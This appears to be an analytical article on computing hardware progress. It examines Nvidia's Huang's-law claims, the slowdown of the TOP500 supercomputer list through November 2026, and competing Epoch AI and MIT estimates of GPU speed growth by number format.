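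This supports part of Nvidia's case, since running the same model faster is useful however the gain came about. But being nearly as accurate as 6 bits is a weaker result than matching 16 bits, and users who need more accuracy get less of the gain. For example, peak speed for training that still runs at 8 bits without sparsity would rise 263-fold from the P100 to Blackwell. Sparsity is harder to defend as a general gain because it depends on where the zeros fall in the data.

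Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, give some further support. Dally's 2023 slides report that the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first results two and a half years earlier, a doubling every 11 months. But better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster over the same period, so part of the improvement would have come without a new chip. Both figures are the best results across several tasks.

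Generating text benefits less from faster arithmetic. Dally explained in Singapore that a chip must read all of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to produce each new token. When few users share the chip, its memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. The P100's memory could deliver 732 gigabytes a second, and the fastest memory in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which run to 2025, delivers 7,700, a 10.5-fold gain. Storing weights in 4.5 bits instead of 16 cuts the amount to read by a factor of 3.6, which brings the combined gain to nearly 40-fold, far below 1,000-fold.

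Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) object that the 2024 version of Huang's law rests on five GPU generations, while their own study covers 102 GPUs. They also consider it implausible, for physical and practical reasons, that number formats can keep getting shorter. They find mixing formats questionable even for describing past growth, and plainly wrong for forecasting. They put the law's growth rate at 138% a year, 65 percentage points above their own highest estimate, which includes sparsity.

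Of their two objections, the one about shorter formats and sparsity matters more. Removing both from Nvidia's comparison lowers its growth rate from about 138% a year to 84%. The MIT group's estimate for dense 16-bit speed is 62%. Measured in doublings per year, formats and sparsity explain about two-thirds of the difference between Nvidia's rate and the MIT group's, and the choice of chips and years explains the rest. The P100 is an especially favourable starting point because tensor cores arrived just after it.

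The MIT group's own 16-bit trend also changes format, because its pre-2016 figures are 32-bit speeds. The group replies that these were the speeds users of those chips could get, and that it doesn't assume formats will keep shrinking. The first point is close to Nvidia's own argument, so the real disagreement is over the second, which concerns forecasting.

### How the law has fared since 2020

Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, argued in 2020 that Huang's law did not exist. As The Chip Letter summarises his case, the gains depended on Moore's law, the record was too short, and manufacturers were using up the easiest improvements. He proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the law held.

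The Chip Letter replies that manufacturing had contributed little of the gain by 2023 and that eleven years of progress deserved some credit. It concedes the point about easy improvements and proposes a weaker law, under which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but by less and less over time.

Dally's forecast of annual doubling was accurate at first. Starting from the A100's 1,248 in 2020, it gives 19,968 for 2024, almost exactly the 20,000 Nvidia announced for Blackwell. For 2026 it gives about 80,000, but Rubin reaches 50,000, which lengthens the average doubling time since 2020 to 1.13 years. If speed had kept doubling every 0.8 years after Blackwell, it would have reached about 113,000 by 2026, more than twice Rubin's speed.

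Rubin's fastest format is FP4, the same as Blackwell's, so Rubin is the first test of Huang's law without a new, shorter format. On Nvidia's preferred measure, which includes sparsity, speed rose 2.5-fold in two years. This is still faster than Moore's law, consistent with the weaker version of Huang's law. Without sparsity, FP4 speed rose 3.5-fold, a larger gain because sparsity adds less on Rubin than on Blackwell. Nvidia has therefore found ways to speed up 4-bit arithmetic without shortening the numbers again. Dense 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold over the same two years, a doubling about every three years.

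## The slowdown of the TOP500 list, 2013 to November 2026

Since June 2013 the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500 list has doubled about every 25 months, compared with every 13.7 months over the list's first twenty years. At the earlier rate the total would have reached about 780 exaFLOP/s by November 2026, 40 times the actual 19.57 exaFLOP/s. Supercomputers for science did improve more slowly, but the list also omits many of the largest machines because their owners don't enter them, and its FP64 test captures little of the performance of chips designed for AI.

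### Breaks in 2008 and 2013

The 500th machine fell below its long-term trend in June 2008, five years before the list's average did. In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues traced the change to growth in the number of processors per machine, which fell from 29% a year to 7% after 2008. Speed per processor kept growing by 45% a year. Together, these two rates match the 500th machine's 55% annual growth since then (1.45 × 1.07 ≈ 1.55).

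Benhari and colleagues (2024) put the break in the second half of 2013. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reported that growth since then had fitted Moore's law exactly. Benhari and colleagues date the break later than Strohmaier and colleagues do because they plotted the list's average and its No. 1 machine, and the largest installations dominate both. Strohmaier and colleagues also take Moore's law to mean doubling every 18 months, so they describe growth of 55% as slightly below it, while Benhari and colleagues take it to mean doubling every two years.

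Strohmaier explained in 2019 why the largest machines stayed on trend for five more years, as The Next Platform reported. Most buyers near the bottom of the list were companies. Once Dennard scaling failed, new machines no longer offered the speedup these companies expected, so they bought smaller ones or none at all. National laboratories have fairly stable annual budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a bigger machine. By 2013 they could no longer keep lengthening the time between purchases. The Next Platform suggests that the switch to accelerators also helped the large machines, but a centre can make that switch only once.

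The 2024 paper also gives an overall average doubling time of 1.87 years, which is hard to reconcile with the list's totals. The total doubled 17.5 times in the twenty years to June 2013 and 6.5 times in the next 13.4 years, an average of once every 1.39 years over the whole record. The published figure is much closer to the 2.08 years measured since 2013. No single average describes both periods. Over the next ten years, a doubling time of 1.39 years would give a 146-fold increase, while 2.08 years would give a 28-fold increase.

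### Growth in four-year steps

Benhari and colleagues calculated how much the list grew in each four-year period from November 2010 to November 2022. The last row below extends their calculation to November 2026.

| Period | Gain, No. 1 | Doubling time | Gain, all 500 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 13.2-fold | 1.1 years | 7.1-fold | 1.4 years |
| 2014–2018 | 4.2-fold | 1.9 years | 4.6-fold | 1.8 years |
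| 2018–2022 | 7.7-fold | 1.4 years | 3.4-fold | 2.2 years |
| 2022–2026 | 2.0-fold | 4.0 years | 4.0-fold | 2.0 years |

The list's total performance has doubled about every two years for twelve years, so the finding of Moore's-law growth holds up well on later data. The speed of the No. 1 system has grown much less steadily. It rose 65-fold from Tianhe-2 in June 2013 to China's LineShine in June 2026, from 33.86 petaFLOP/s to 2.198 exaFLOP/s, doubling every 2.2 years on average. But it only doubled in the last four of those years, after the American machine Frontier took first place in June 2022 with 1.10 exaFLOP/s.

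That four-year doubling time overstates the slowdown, because Frontier was an unusually large step. It was 2.5 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku, the leader it replaced. Starting with Fugaku in 2020 instead gives a doubling time of about two and a half years.

The performance of the 500th machine has grown more slowly than the list's total. It rose from 96.6 TFLOP/s in June 2013 to 2,857 TFLOP/s in November 2026, doubling only every 2.7 years. Moore's-law growth therefore describes the total but not machines near the bottom of the list. The five machines above one exaFLOP/s now supply 38% of the total.

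In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues expected performance to grow about 100-fold in eleven years, instead of the historical 1,000-fold. TOP500 reported a total of 420 petaFLOP/s for November 2015 and 206.3 TFLOP/s for the 500th machine. By November 2026, eleven years later, the total had grown 47-fold, the performance of the 500th machine 14-fold and that of the No. 1 machine 65-fold. The forecast was too high even though it allowed for the slowdown, but Strohmaier and colleagues had warned that growth would slow further once Moore's law weakened.

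Estimates of the shortfall depend heavily on the baseline. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) estimated that if past trends had continued, the top machine would have had a peak of perhaps 8 exaFLOP/s, about three times the actual leader's peak. Extending the 1993–2013 trend for the No. 1 machine to the same date gives a Linpack speed of more than 120 exaFLOP/s.

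### The first exaFLOP/s machines

In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to exceed one exaFLOP/s. It arrived seven years after DARPA's original date and four years after the planners' 2018 target. The step from a petaFLOP/s to an exaFLOP/s took fourteen years, three more than the regular spacing of earlier milestones implied. Horst Simon won his bet that no such machine would exist by 2019. By late 2015, ffoulkes expected one in the first half of the 2020s, probably late in that period, which was slightly too pessimistic.

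Forecasts of power use, by contrast, were too pessimistic. According to Benhari and colleagues, Peter Kogge and Timothy Dysart projected in 2011 that only machines with accelerators would reach an exaFLOP/s, and that they would draw up to 100 megawatts. In 2023 Frontier ran Linpack at 1.194 exaFLOP/s on 22.7 megawatts, or 19 picojoules per operation. That is just under the planners' limit of 20, which Kogge's panel had thought far out of reach.

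Kogge and Dysart were right that a system with accelerators would be the first to reach one exaflop, since Frontier does most of its arithmetic on AMD GPUs. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has since reached twice Frontier's original speed with 304-core processors, and its TOP500 entry lists no separate accelerator. LineShine is about as energy-efficient as Frontier was in 2023.

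TOP500 published these figures for the five exaFLOP/s machines in June 2026. HPL-MxP is a version of Linpack that permits lower-precision arithmetic.

| Machine | Linpack (exaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | GigaFLOP/s per watt | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 | 11.4 |
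| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 | 7.9 |

Only JUPITER fits within the 20-megawatt limit that planners set in 2010. It joined the group in November 2025, after its owners submitted a new measurement. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the list until LineShine appeared. El Capitan's score rose from 1.742 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2025* (2025) to 1.809 in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), after the laboratory reran the test with about 3% more cores. Frontier's score has risen by 23% since its debut. The list's total can therefore grow a little without any new machines.

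### The list of November 2026

The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" according to TOP500 (2026), and the same ten machines at the top as in June. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* ["The most boring TOP500 in history, but with a small Chinese surprise"] (2026). The speed needed to enter the list rose by 7.3%, and the speed of the 50th machine by 12%. The fastest new system, South Korea's HANGANG, entered at No. 12 with 342.6 petaFLOP/s.

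If the total kept growing by 4.4% every six months, it would take eight years to double. But one half-year is a poor guide to the trend, because a few purchases can account for most of the growth. In the previous six months the total had risen by 25%, and LineShine accounted for 59% of that increase. Over the full year to November 2026 the total grew by 31%, a rate that would double it every 2.6 years.

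Large centres also tend to buy at similar times. The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024) describes a cycle of about three years, which makes progress uneven. The US Department of Energy was funding nine more machines as of late 2025. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, which entered the latest list at No. 14, is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD.

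Turnover has been low for longer than growth has. About 190 systems entered each list until 2012. Benhari and colleagues found that the number had fallen to about 50 per list, or 100 a year, and had stayed there since 2020. They expected it to remain at that level, which implies that a machine stays on the list for five years on average. In November 2025, 45 systems entered. At 27 per list, the average stay would eventually exceed nine years, but supercomputers typically last only five to seven, so turnover has to recover unless owners start keeping their machines much longer.

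The same paper projects an average speed of about 130 petaFLOP/s per system in 2030. The average in November 2026 was 39 petaFLOP/s. To reach 130 by November 2030, it would have to double every 2.3 years, which is slightly slower than the rate since 2013. Doubling every two years would bring it to 157. The projection is on course despite the weak half-year, but if growth stayed at 4.4% every six months, the average would reach only 55 petaFLOP/s.

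A typical machine would be slower than an average of 130 petaFLOP/s. Today's average is already well above the 100th system's 22.7 petaFLOP/s, so more than 400 of the 500 machines are below it.

### Causes of slower progress

Strohmaier favours the end of Dennard scaling as the explanation for the slowdown. Chips kept getting faster, but large machines became more expensive to run because each generation of chips saved less energy, so owners who wanted more performance had to buy more electricity.

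*TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) described how electricity supply limits growth. The most power-hungry machine on the list drew about 2 megawatts in 2007 and 17.8 megawatts a decade later. An owner whose building can't supply more electricity has to build a larger facility, wait for more efficient chips or rent capacity from a cloud company. This would help explain why buyers almost stopped adding processors.

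Three leading machines give a rough measure of the effect:

| From | To | Growth in power per year | Doubling time of speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | Tianhe-2, 2013 | 21% | 1.5 years |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | LineShine, 2026 | 7% | 2.7 years |

On these figures, slower gains in energy efficiency account for about three-fifths of the slowdown at No. 1, and slower growth in electricity use accounts for the rest. The shares would be somewhat different with other machines. Aurora, for example, gets half as much speed from each watt as LineShine.

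Efficiency has improved little since 2023. The best figure on the Green500, which ranks the same systems by speed per watt, rose from 4.5 gigaFLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023, but had reached only 73.3 by June 2026. The ten most efficient systems on the June 2026 list all used Nvidia's Hopper chips (2022) or AMD's MI300A (2023). Newer AI chips have not displaced these chips because manufacturers have put most of their recent effort into shorter number formats.

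Programs limited by memory have gained even less. The HPCG benchmark solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Its top score rose more than fivefold from 2018 to 2022, to Fugaku's 16 petaFLOP/s, and has since risen only to LineShine's 22. LineShine runs HPCG at 1% of its Linpack speed. Since 2022, the top HPCG score has grown more slowly than the top Linpack score, although in 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues thought alternative benchmarks would be unlikely to change the observed trends much.

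Tight budgets kept owners from making up the difference by buying more hardware. Jack Dongarra, who created Linpack and co-edits the list, told The Next Platform in 2015 that the list was "depressed", and he did not think centres were simply waiting for new designs. Feldman reported that by 2017 the market analysts at Hyperion had cut their forecast of annual growth in supercomputer sales from 7.3% to 5.8%. With spending growing that slowly, almost all of the list's 40% annual growth has to come from faster hardware for the same money.

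Owners have also kept their machines longer, but this explains little of the gap. If processors improve by 45% a year, a machine that is one year older is about 30% slower. A higher average age therefore lowers the list's total, but it no longer slows growth once the age stops rising. Even five extra years would lower the total by a factor of 6.4, whereas the total is a factor of 40 below the old trend. Longer service is also partly a result of the slowdown, since owners have less reason to replace a machine when new ones are only moderately faster.

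Competition from AI companies is a plausible cause of the recent lull. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the small number of new systems to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The Next Platform argued a year earlier that generative AI now sets the industry's buying cycle. If AI companies outbid laboratories for chips, scientists really do get slower machines, even while the world's computing capacity grows quickly. But this competition became intense only in the 2020s, so it cannot explain the breaks in 2008 and 2013. A single list with few new systems could also reflect an ordinary gap between purchases.

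### Machines missing from the list

China has largely stopped submitting systems to the TOP500. It had 109 systems on the list in November 2015 and 18 in November 2026, when the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China is known to have several unsubmitted machines of roughly exaFLOP/s speed, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). TOP500 received no large Chinese system other than LineShine for the November 2026 list.

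Unlisted Chinese machines could change which machine held first place and when, but they would affect the list's total performance much less. Even three more machines as fast as LineShine would raise the total by only a third.

The missing machines of cloud and AI companies are a larger gap in the list. Microsoft's Eagle, at No. 7, is the only cloud company's machine in the top ten. In late 2025 five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in the Russian magazine Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). Leading AI supercomputers have grown about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold for the TOP500 total. The absence of these machines makes overall progress in computing look slower than it was, but it does not mean that the laboratories and universities still on the list had faster machines than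 their scores suggest.

Linpack would understate the performance of many AI machines even if their owners submitted them. Nvidia's 40,000-GPU Rubin site, for example, would have an FP64 peak of only 1.3 exaFLOP/s, compared with 160 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits. If it reached 80% of that FP64 peak, as LineShine does, it would rank fourth, behind Frontier. The decline of FP64 therefore slows progress for programs that need 64-bit arithmetic and hides progress for those that can use shorter formats.

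The difference shows in results on HPL-MxP, which measures mixed-precision speed. In June 2026, CHIE-4, a machine with Nvidia B200 GPUs at the Japanese company SoftBank, ranked 21st on Linpack but seventh on HPL-MxP, where it ran at 24 times its Linpack speed. LineShine ran at only 3.6 times its Linpack speed. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score was more than twice LineShine's, so it would have stayed in first place if the list had ranked machines by mixed-precision speed.

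### Getting FP64 accuracy from low-precision units

One of the two main ways to use AI hardware for calculations that need FP64 accuracy is mixed-precision refinement, which HPL-MxP tests. The machine first factors the matrix, the step that takes the most computation, in a short format such as FP16. It then checks in FP64 how far the approximate answer is from satisfying the equations, uses the factored matrix to calculate a correction, and repeats the check and correction until the answer is accurate enough. For $n$ equations, factoring takes on the order of $n^3$ operations and each check only about $n^2$, so nearly all the work runs at the short format's higher speed.

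This technique works well for systems of equations in which small rounding errors do not grow too large. It is not a general replacement for FP64, and The Next Platform doubts that many scientific programs use it yet. The ordinary TOP500 rules do not allow it.

Emulation instead builds each FP64 multiplication out of shorter ones. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, is named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It works much like long multiplication, in which a person multiplies large numbers one digit at a time:

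1. The program splits every FP64 number in two matrices into several pieces, each short enough for a low-precision unit to handle exactly.
2. Tensor cores multiply the pieces of one matrix by the pieces of the other.
3. The program scales the partial products and adds them in a wider format, which keeps the digits that a short format would lose.

An FP64 number has 53 significant bits. The more precise version of FP8 has four, so a simple scheme needs 14 pieces per number and up to 196 products for each original multiplication. Rubin performs about 530 FP8 operations in the time of one FP64 operation. In theory, emulating FP64 with FP8 would be about 2.7 times as fast as using the chip's own FP64 units. Programs can save time by skipping the smallest products, but splitting and recombining the numbers adds work, and matrices that mix very large and very small values need more pieces.

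Emulation helps most with large matrix multiplications, which dominate Linpack. It would do little for programs like HPCG, whose speed is limited by memory access. The TOP500's existing rules settle the case of runs that compute a rough answer and repair it afterwards, but emulation is a harder case because it can match FP64 accuracy at every multiplication. If the editors accepted emulated runs, a 2.7-fold gain would equal about three years of growth at the list's recent pace. Like the switch to accelerators, this would be a one-time gain and would not make later machines improve any faster.

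## Chip speed in larger datasets, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's comparisons use only a handful of chips, but two research groups have fitted trends to many more. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, while Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT find growth of 62% a year, or a doubling every 1.43 years. Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's move to 16-bit tensor cores in 2016 and 2017. Since then, the 16-bit speed of its best chips has doubled about every 1.8 years.

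### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's 2023 study, by Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos, used two datasets. One covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in machine-learning experiments, including Nvidia GPUs and Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The other covered 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of which AI researchers seldom used.

Among the AI accelerators, FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. The general GPUs were slower on average but improved at nearly the same rate, so restricting the sample to AI accelerators raised the trend line without making it much steeper.

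The study could not fit a trend for 16-bit tensor cores, because only eight of its chips had a published figure. It compared formats within each chip instead, dividing the speed in a shorter format by the same chip's FP32 speed:

| Format | Average gain over FP32 | Gain on the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (tensor cores) | 5-fold | 7-fold |
| FP16 (tensor cores) | 8-fold | 15-fold |
| INT8, 8-bit integers (tensor cores) | 13-fold | 30-fold |

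The study reports an average eightfold gain from 16-bit formats, but rounds it up to tenfold in its summary and calls it "very speculative" in its conclusion. Its averages also leave out chips that gained nothing from shorter formats, so they describe hardware designed for those formats. Even so, an eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of FP32 progress at the study's rate, and a developer could get it by changing the number format on a chip they already have.

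Epoch AI has since expanded the dataset to more than 180 accelerators, and the 36% figure comes from this larger collection. The dataset includes a chip if someone trained a notable AI model on it, if a large cloud company rents it out for AI, or if its maker clearly designed it for AI. Epoch AI lists 16-bit speed separately for general-purpose units and tensor cores, so a chip like the H100 appears twice, at about 130 TFLOP/s and at 990 TFLOP/s, respectively.

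The general-purpose list still contains tensor-core speeds for Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI300X. These speeds are many times higher than the chips' general-purpose speeds, and because both chips are recent, including them would make any line fitted to that list steeper.

FP32 growth has probably slowed since the 2023 study. Del Sozzo and colleagues report a more recent Epoch AI figure of 28% a year, a doubling every 2.8 years, which is outside the 2023 study's interval. Nvidia's chips show the same slowdown. The H100 of 2022 reaches 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its general-purpose units, and the B200 of 2024 reaches only 75 TFLOP/s.

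Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown about 1.6-fold, or 60%, a year since 2015. At that rate it doubles every year and a half, almost the MIT rate. The overview doesn't specify the number format, but Nvidia's GPUs had neither 16-bit hardware nor tensor cores in 2015, so a measure of the speed available for AI would include the gains from both. This rate can therefore be consistent with Epoch AI's slower figure of 36% a year.

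### The MIT estimates

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's datacenter GPUs because most of the world's AI work runs on them. They fitted one trend to all 102 GPU models, released from 2007 to 2025, and another to the best GPU of each year.

| Format | All GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time | Best each year: growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years | 69% | 1.32 years |
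| FP32, including TF32 | 51% | 1.67 years | 58% | 1.5 years |
| FP64, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40% | 2.05 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| FP64, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20% | 3.79 years | – | – |

Each year's best chip was the GPU with the highest average speed across FP16, FP32 and FP64, among models with a published price. Recent GPUs are so much faster in FP16 that it dominates the average, and this method mostly selects the chip with the highest FP16 speed.

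The full dataset counts every model once, so it does not reflect how widely customers used each chip. It includes low-power cards such as the L4 of 2023, whose 16-bit speed of about 120 TFLOP/s is an eighth of the H100's. The MIT group criticises Epoch AI for giving too much weight to seldom-used hardware, but a milder version of that criticism applies to the MIT group's own 62% figure.

Broader samples can give much slower growth. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues, cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, found that GPU speed rose by 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 years. Their data covered laptop, desktop and datacenter GPUs and left out tensor cores. That may be a fair estimate for someone buying a gaming PC, but it is of little use for judging AI hardware.

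### Why 36% and 62% differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of chips and how tensor cores are treated. Their use of FP32 speeds for the oldest chips also widens the gap.

The range of chips included seems to matter least. Restricting the MIT data to each year's best chip changes the 16-bit growth rate by only about six percentage points, and Epoch AI's 2023 study found nearly equal growth for AI accelerators and for GPUs in general. Neither comparison exactly reproduces the difference between the two groups' samples, but both suggest an effect well below 26 points.

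Tensor cores have a much larger effect, as Epoch AI's table shows. On general-purpose units, 16-bit speed rose from 21 TFLOP/s on the P100 (2016) to about 130 on the H100, doubling roughly every two and a half years. On tensor cores, it rose from 125 on the V100 (2017) to 990 on the H100, doubling every 1.8 years. Moving from the P100's general-purpose units to the H100's tensor cores raised speed from 21 to 990 TFLOP/s, a doubling every 1.2 years. Separate trends for the two kinds of unit exclude the gain from this switch, which a pooled trend includes.

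The FP32 substitution adds another factor of two to the growth in the MIT series, because the P100, the first of these GPUs with 16-bit hardware, ran FP16 twice as fast as FP32. Epoch AI's 16-bit list starts with the P100, so it excludes this doubling.

Using 16-bit arithmetic doubled speed relative to FP32, and tensor cores multiplied it by another four, for a total factor of about eight. Nvidia (2019), for example, rates the V100 at 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 TFLOP/s on tensor cores.

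How much would an eightfold jump add to a fitted growth rate? If chips are spread evenly over $L$ years, and speed jumps by $s$ doublings after a fraction $p$ of that time, ordinary regression raises the slope by

$$\Delta = \frac{6\,p\,(1-p)\,s}{L}$$

doublings a year. The MIT data span 18 years, and the jump of three doublings came a little over halfway through, so $\Delta$ is about 0.25. Simply spreading three doublings over 18 years would give 0.17. Regression gives more because the line has to tilt to pass near both the low early points and the high late ones.

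Growth of 62% a year is 0.70 doublings a year. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.45, or growth of 37% a year, nearly the same as Epoch AI's figure. The method is too rough to reliably give such close agreement, because the MIT chips are not evenly spread and many of the smaller models gained less than eightfold. But the jump is clearly big enough to account for most of the gap.

### Whether the jump makes the trend too steep

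The MIT rate is a good guide to the future only if chips kept up that pace after the jump, and Nvidia's specifications show whether they did. All speeds below are in TFLOP/s for dense computation, and the FP64 column gives the faster of the general-purpose and tensor-core speeds.

| GPU | Year | Pieces of silicon | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 125 | – | – |
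| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 67 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 37 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2 | 1.25 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

Nvidia advertises 36 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity for a board with eight B300s, which works out to 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU without sparsity. Epoch AI lists 2,500 TFLOP/s, the speed of the B300 in Nvidia's GB300 systems, where the chip may draw more power.

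From the V100 to the B300, 16-bit speed rose 18- to 20-fold in a little over eight years, doubling every 1.9 to 2.0 years. At the MIT rate, it would have risen more than 50-fold, to about 6,500 TFLOP/s. Speed per piece of silicon rose only nine- to tenfold, doubling about every two and a half years.

Starting with the V100 biases the estimate towards slower growth, while the P100, only 14 months older, biases it towards faster growth. From the P100 to the B300, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, almost exactly matching the MIT trend. Fitting a single trend to chips from both sides of the jump helps because comparing two chips can't show which starting point is fairer.

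A simple version of the analysis needs only nine Nvidia datacenter GPUs: the C2050 (2011), K20X (2012), M40 (2015), P100, and the five chips from the V100 to the B300 in the table above. A single straight line fitted to log speed against Epoch AI's release dates gives growth of 77% a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. This is faster than the MIT figure for the best chips because the same jump is spread over 14 years instead of 18. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in log speed, and the fit has no obvious problem.

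The alternative lets the level shift when new hardware arrives:

$$\ln Y = a + bt + c_1 D_1 + c_2 D_2$$

Here $D_1$ is 0 before the P100 and 1 from then on, and $D_2$ is defined the same way for the V100. The fitted growth rate $b$ now excludes the shifts at these two chips and is 48% a year, a doubling every 1.8 years. The two shifts together multiply speed by 8.3, close to the eightfold ratio between tensor-core and FP32 speed on the V100, although the fit was not constrained to match that ratio.

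Neither fit included Rubin, so it can test both. For mid-2026, the single line predicts about 7,200 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the line with shifts predicts about 4,000, which matches Rubin's 4,000. The close match is partly luck, since a release date half a year earlier or later would change that second prediction to about 3,300 or 4,900. The single line would miss by a wide margin on any of those dates.

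AMD's chips support the same reading. In 2017 Nvidia's GPUs already had matrix units, called tensor cores, and AMD's did not. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best GPU that year was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. From 2017 to 2025 AMD's 16-bit speed rose about 100-fold, doubling every 1.2 years, while Nvidia's doubled every 1.9 years. AMD's rate looks so much faster mainly because its speed jump from adding matrix units came during this period, while Nvidia's came just before it.

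### How much of the growth since 2017 was also one-off

Tensor cores have become steadily faster relative to ordinary FP32 units since their introduction in 2017. Their 16-bit speed was eight times FP32 speed on the V100, about 15 or 16 times on the A100 and H100, and about 30 times on the B200 and Rubin. Nvidia has kept favouring the tensor cores, which is the trade-off Del Sozzo and colleagues had in mind when they argued for pooling the two kinds of unit.

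From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, or five doublings. One doubling came from using two pieces of silicon instead of one. About two came from the rising ratio of tensor-core speed to general-purpose speed. The remaining two came from FP32 speed per piece of silicon, which rose from 15.7 to 65 TFLOP/s in nine years, doubling every four and a half years.

Epoch AI's rate of 36% a year underestimates growth over this period. It gives a 16-fold gain from the V100 to Rubin, half the actual gain, while the MIT rate gives a 79-fold gain, two and a half times the actual one. Counting only one of the two pieces of silicon in the B200 and B300 lowers the growth rate in the nine-chip fit from 48% to 37% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates use different chips, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that 36% describes growth per piece of silicon better than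 growth per GPU as Nvidia sells it.

Speed per die (a single piece of silicon) has grown much more slowly since 2022. The B200's gain over the H100 came almost entirely from adding a second die. At 16 bits, the H100's one die reaches 990 TFLOP/s and each of the B300's two dies reaches 1,125 to 1,250, a gain of 14–26% in three years. Rubin raised 16-bit speed per die to 2,000 TFLOP/s, so doubling took almost four years.

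For 16-bit speed over the next few years, 48% a year is a better starting point than 62%, though it already includes a doubling from the second piece of silicon. The eightfold jump of 2016 and 2017 has had no equal in 16-bit speed since, and formats have little or no room left to shrink, according to Epoch AI's 2026 overview. The argument for the faster rate is that jumps keep coming. Tensor cores, 8-bit and 4-bit formats and paired silicon all arrived within eight years, and a forecaster who excluded each one as exceptional would have underestimated every chip since 2017. A pooled trend also allows for inventions nobody has announced.

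### Rubin by format

Whether Rubin is on trend depends on the number format, because Nvidia increased speed far more in some formats than in others. The table compares Rubin with the H100, except in FP4, which the H100 lacks. Rubin's date is again mid-2026, when Nvidia published its datasheet.

| Format | Gain to Rubin | Doubling time | Earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, built-in units | 0.5-fold | speed fell | 2.05 years |
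| FP32, general-purpose units | 1.9-fold | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| TF32 | 4.0-fold | 1.9 years | 1.67 years |
| FP16 | 4.0-fold | 1.9 years | 1.43 years |
| FP8 | 8.8-fold | 1.2 years | 1.43 years |
| FP4, from the B200 | 3.9-fold | 1.2 years | 1.43 years |

The FP32 trend is from Epoch AI's 2023 study, and the others are from the MIT group. That group did not fit trends for FP8 or FP4, but argued that the 16-bit trend should also apply to shorter formats because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

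The rule held for the H100 and B200, but not for Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. Rubin is therefore ahead of the MIT trend in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic but behind it in 16-bit, so companies got more than the historical rate of improvement only if they trained their models at lower precision, such as FP8.

Every Nvidia flagship since the A100 has run TF32 at half its FP16 speed, so both formats have improved by the same factor, 12.8-fold from the A100 to Rubin. This is a doubling every 1.67 years, which matches the MIT trend for 32-bit speed but is slower than the one for 16-bit speed. The two trends differ only because speeds in the two formats grew at different rates before 2020, so whether a format counts as "on trend" can depend heavily on older chips.

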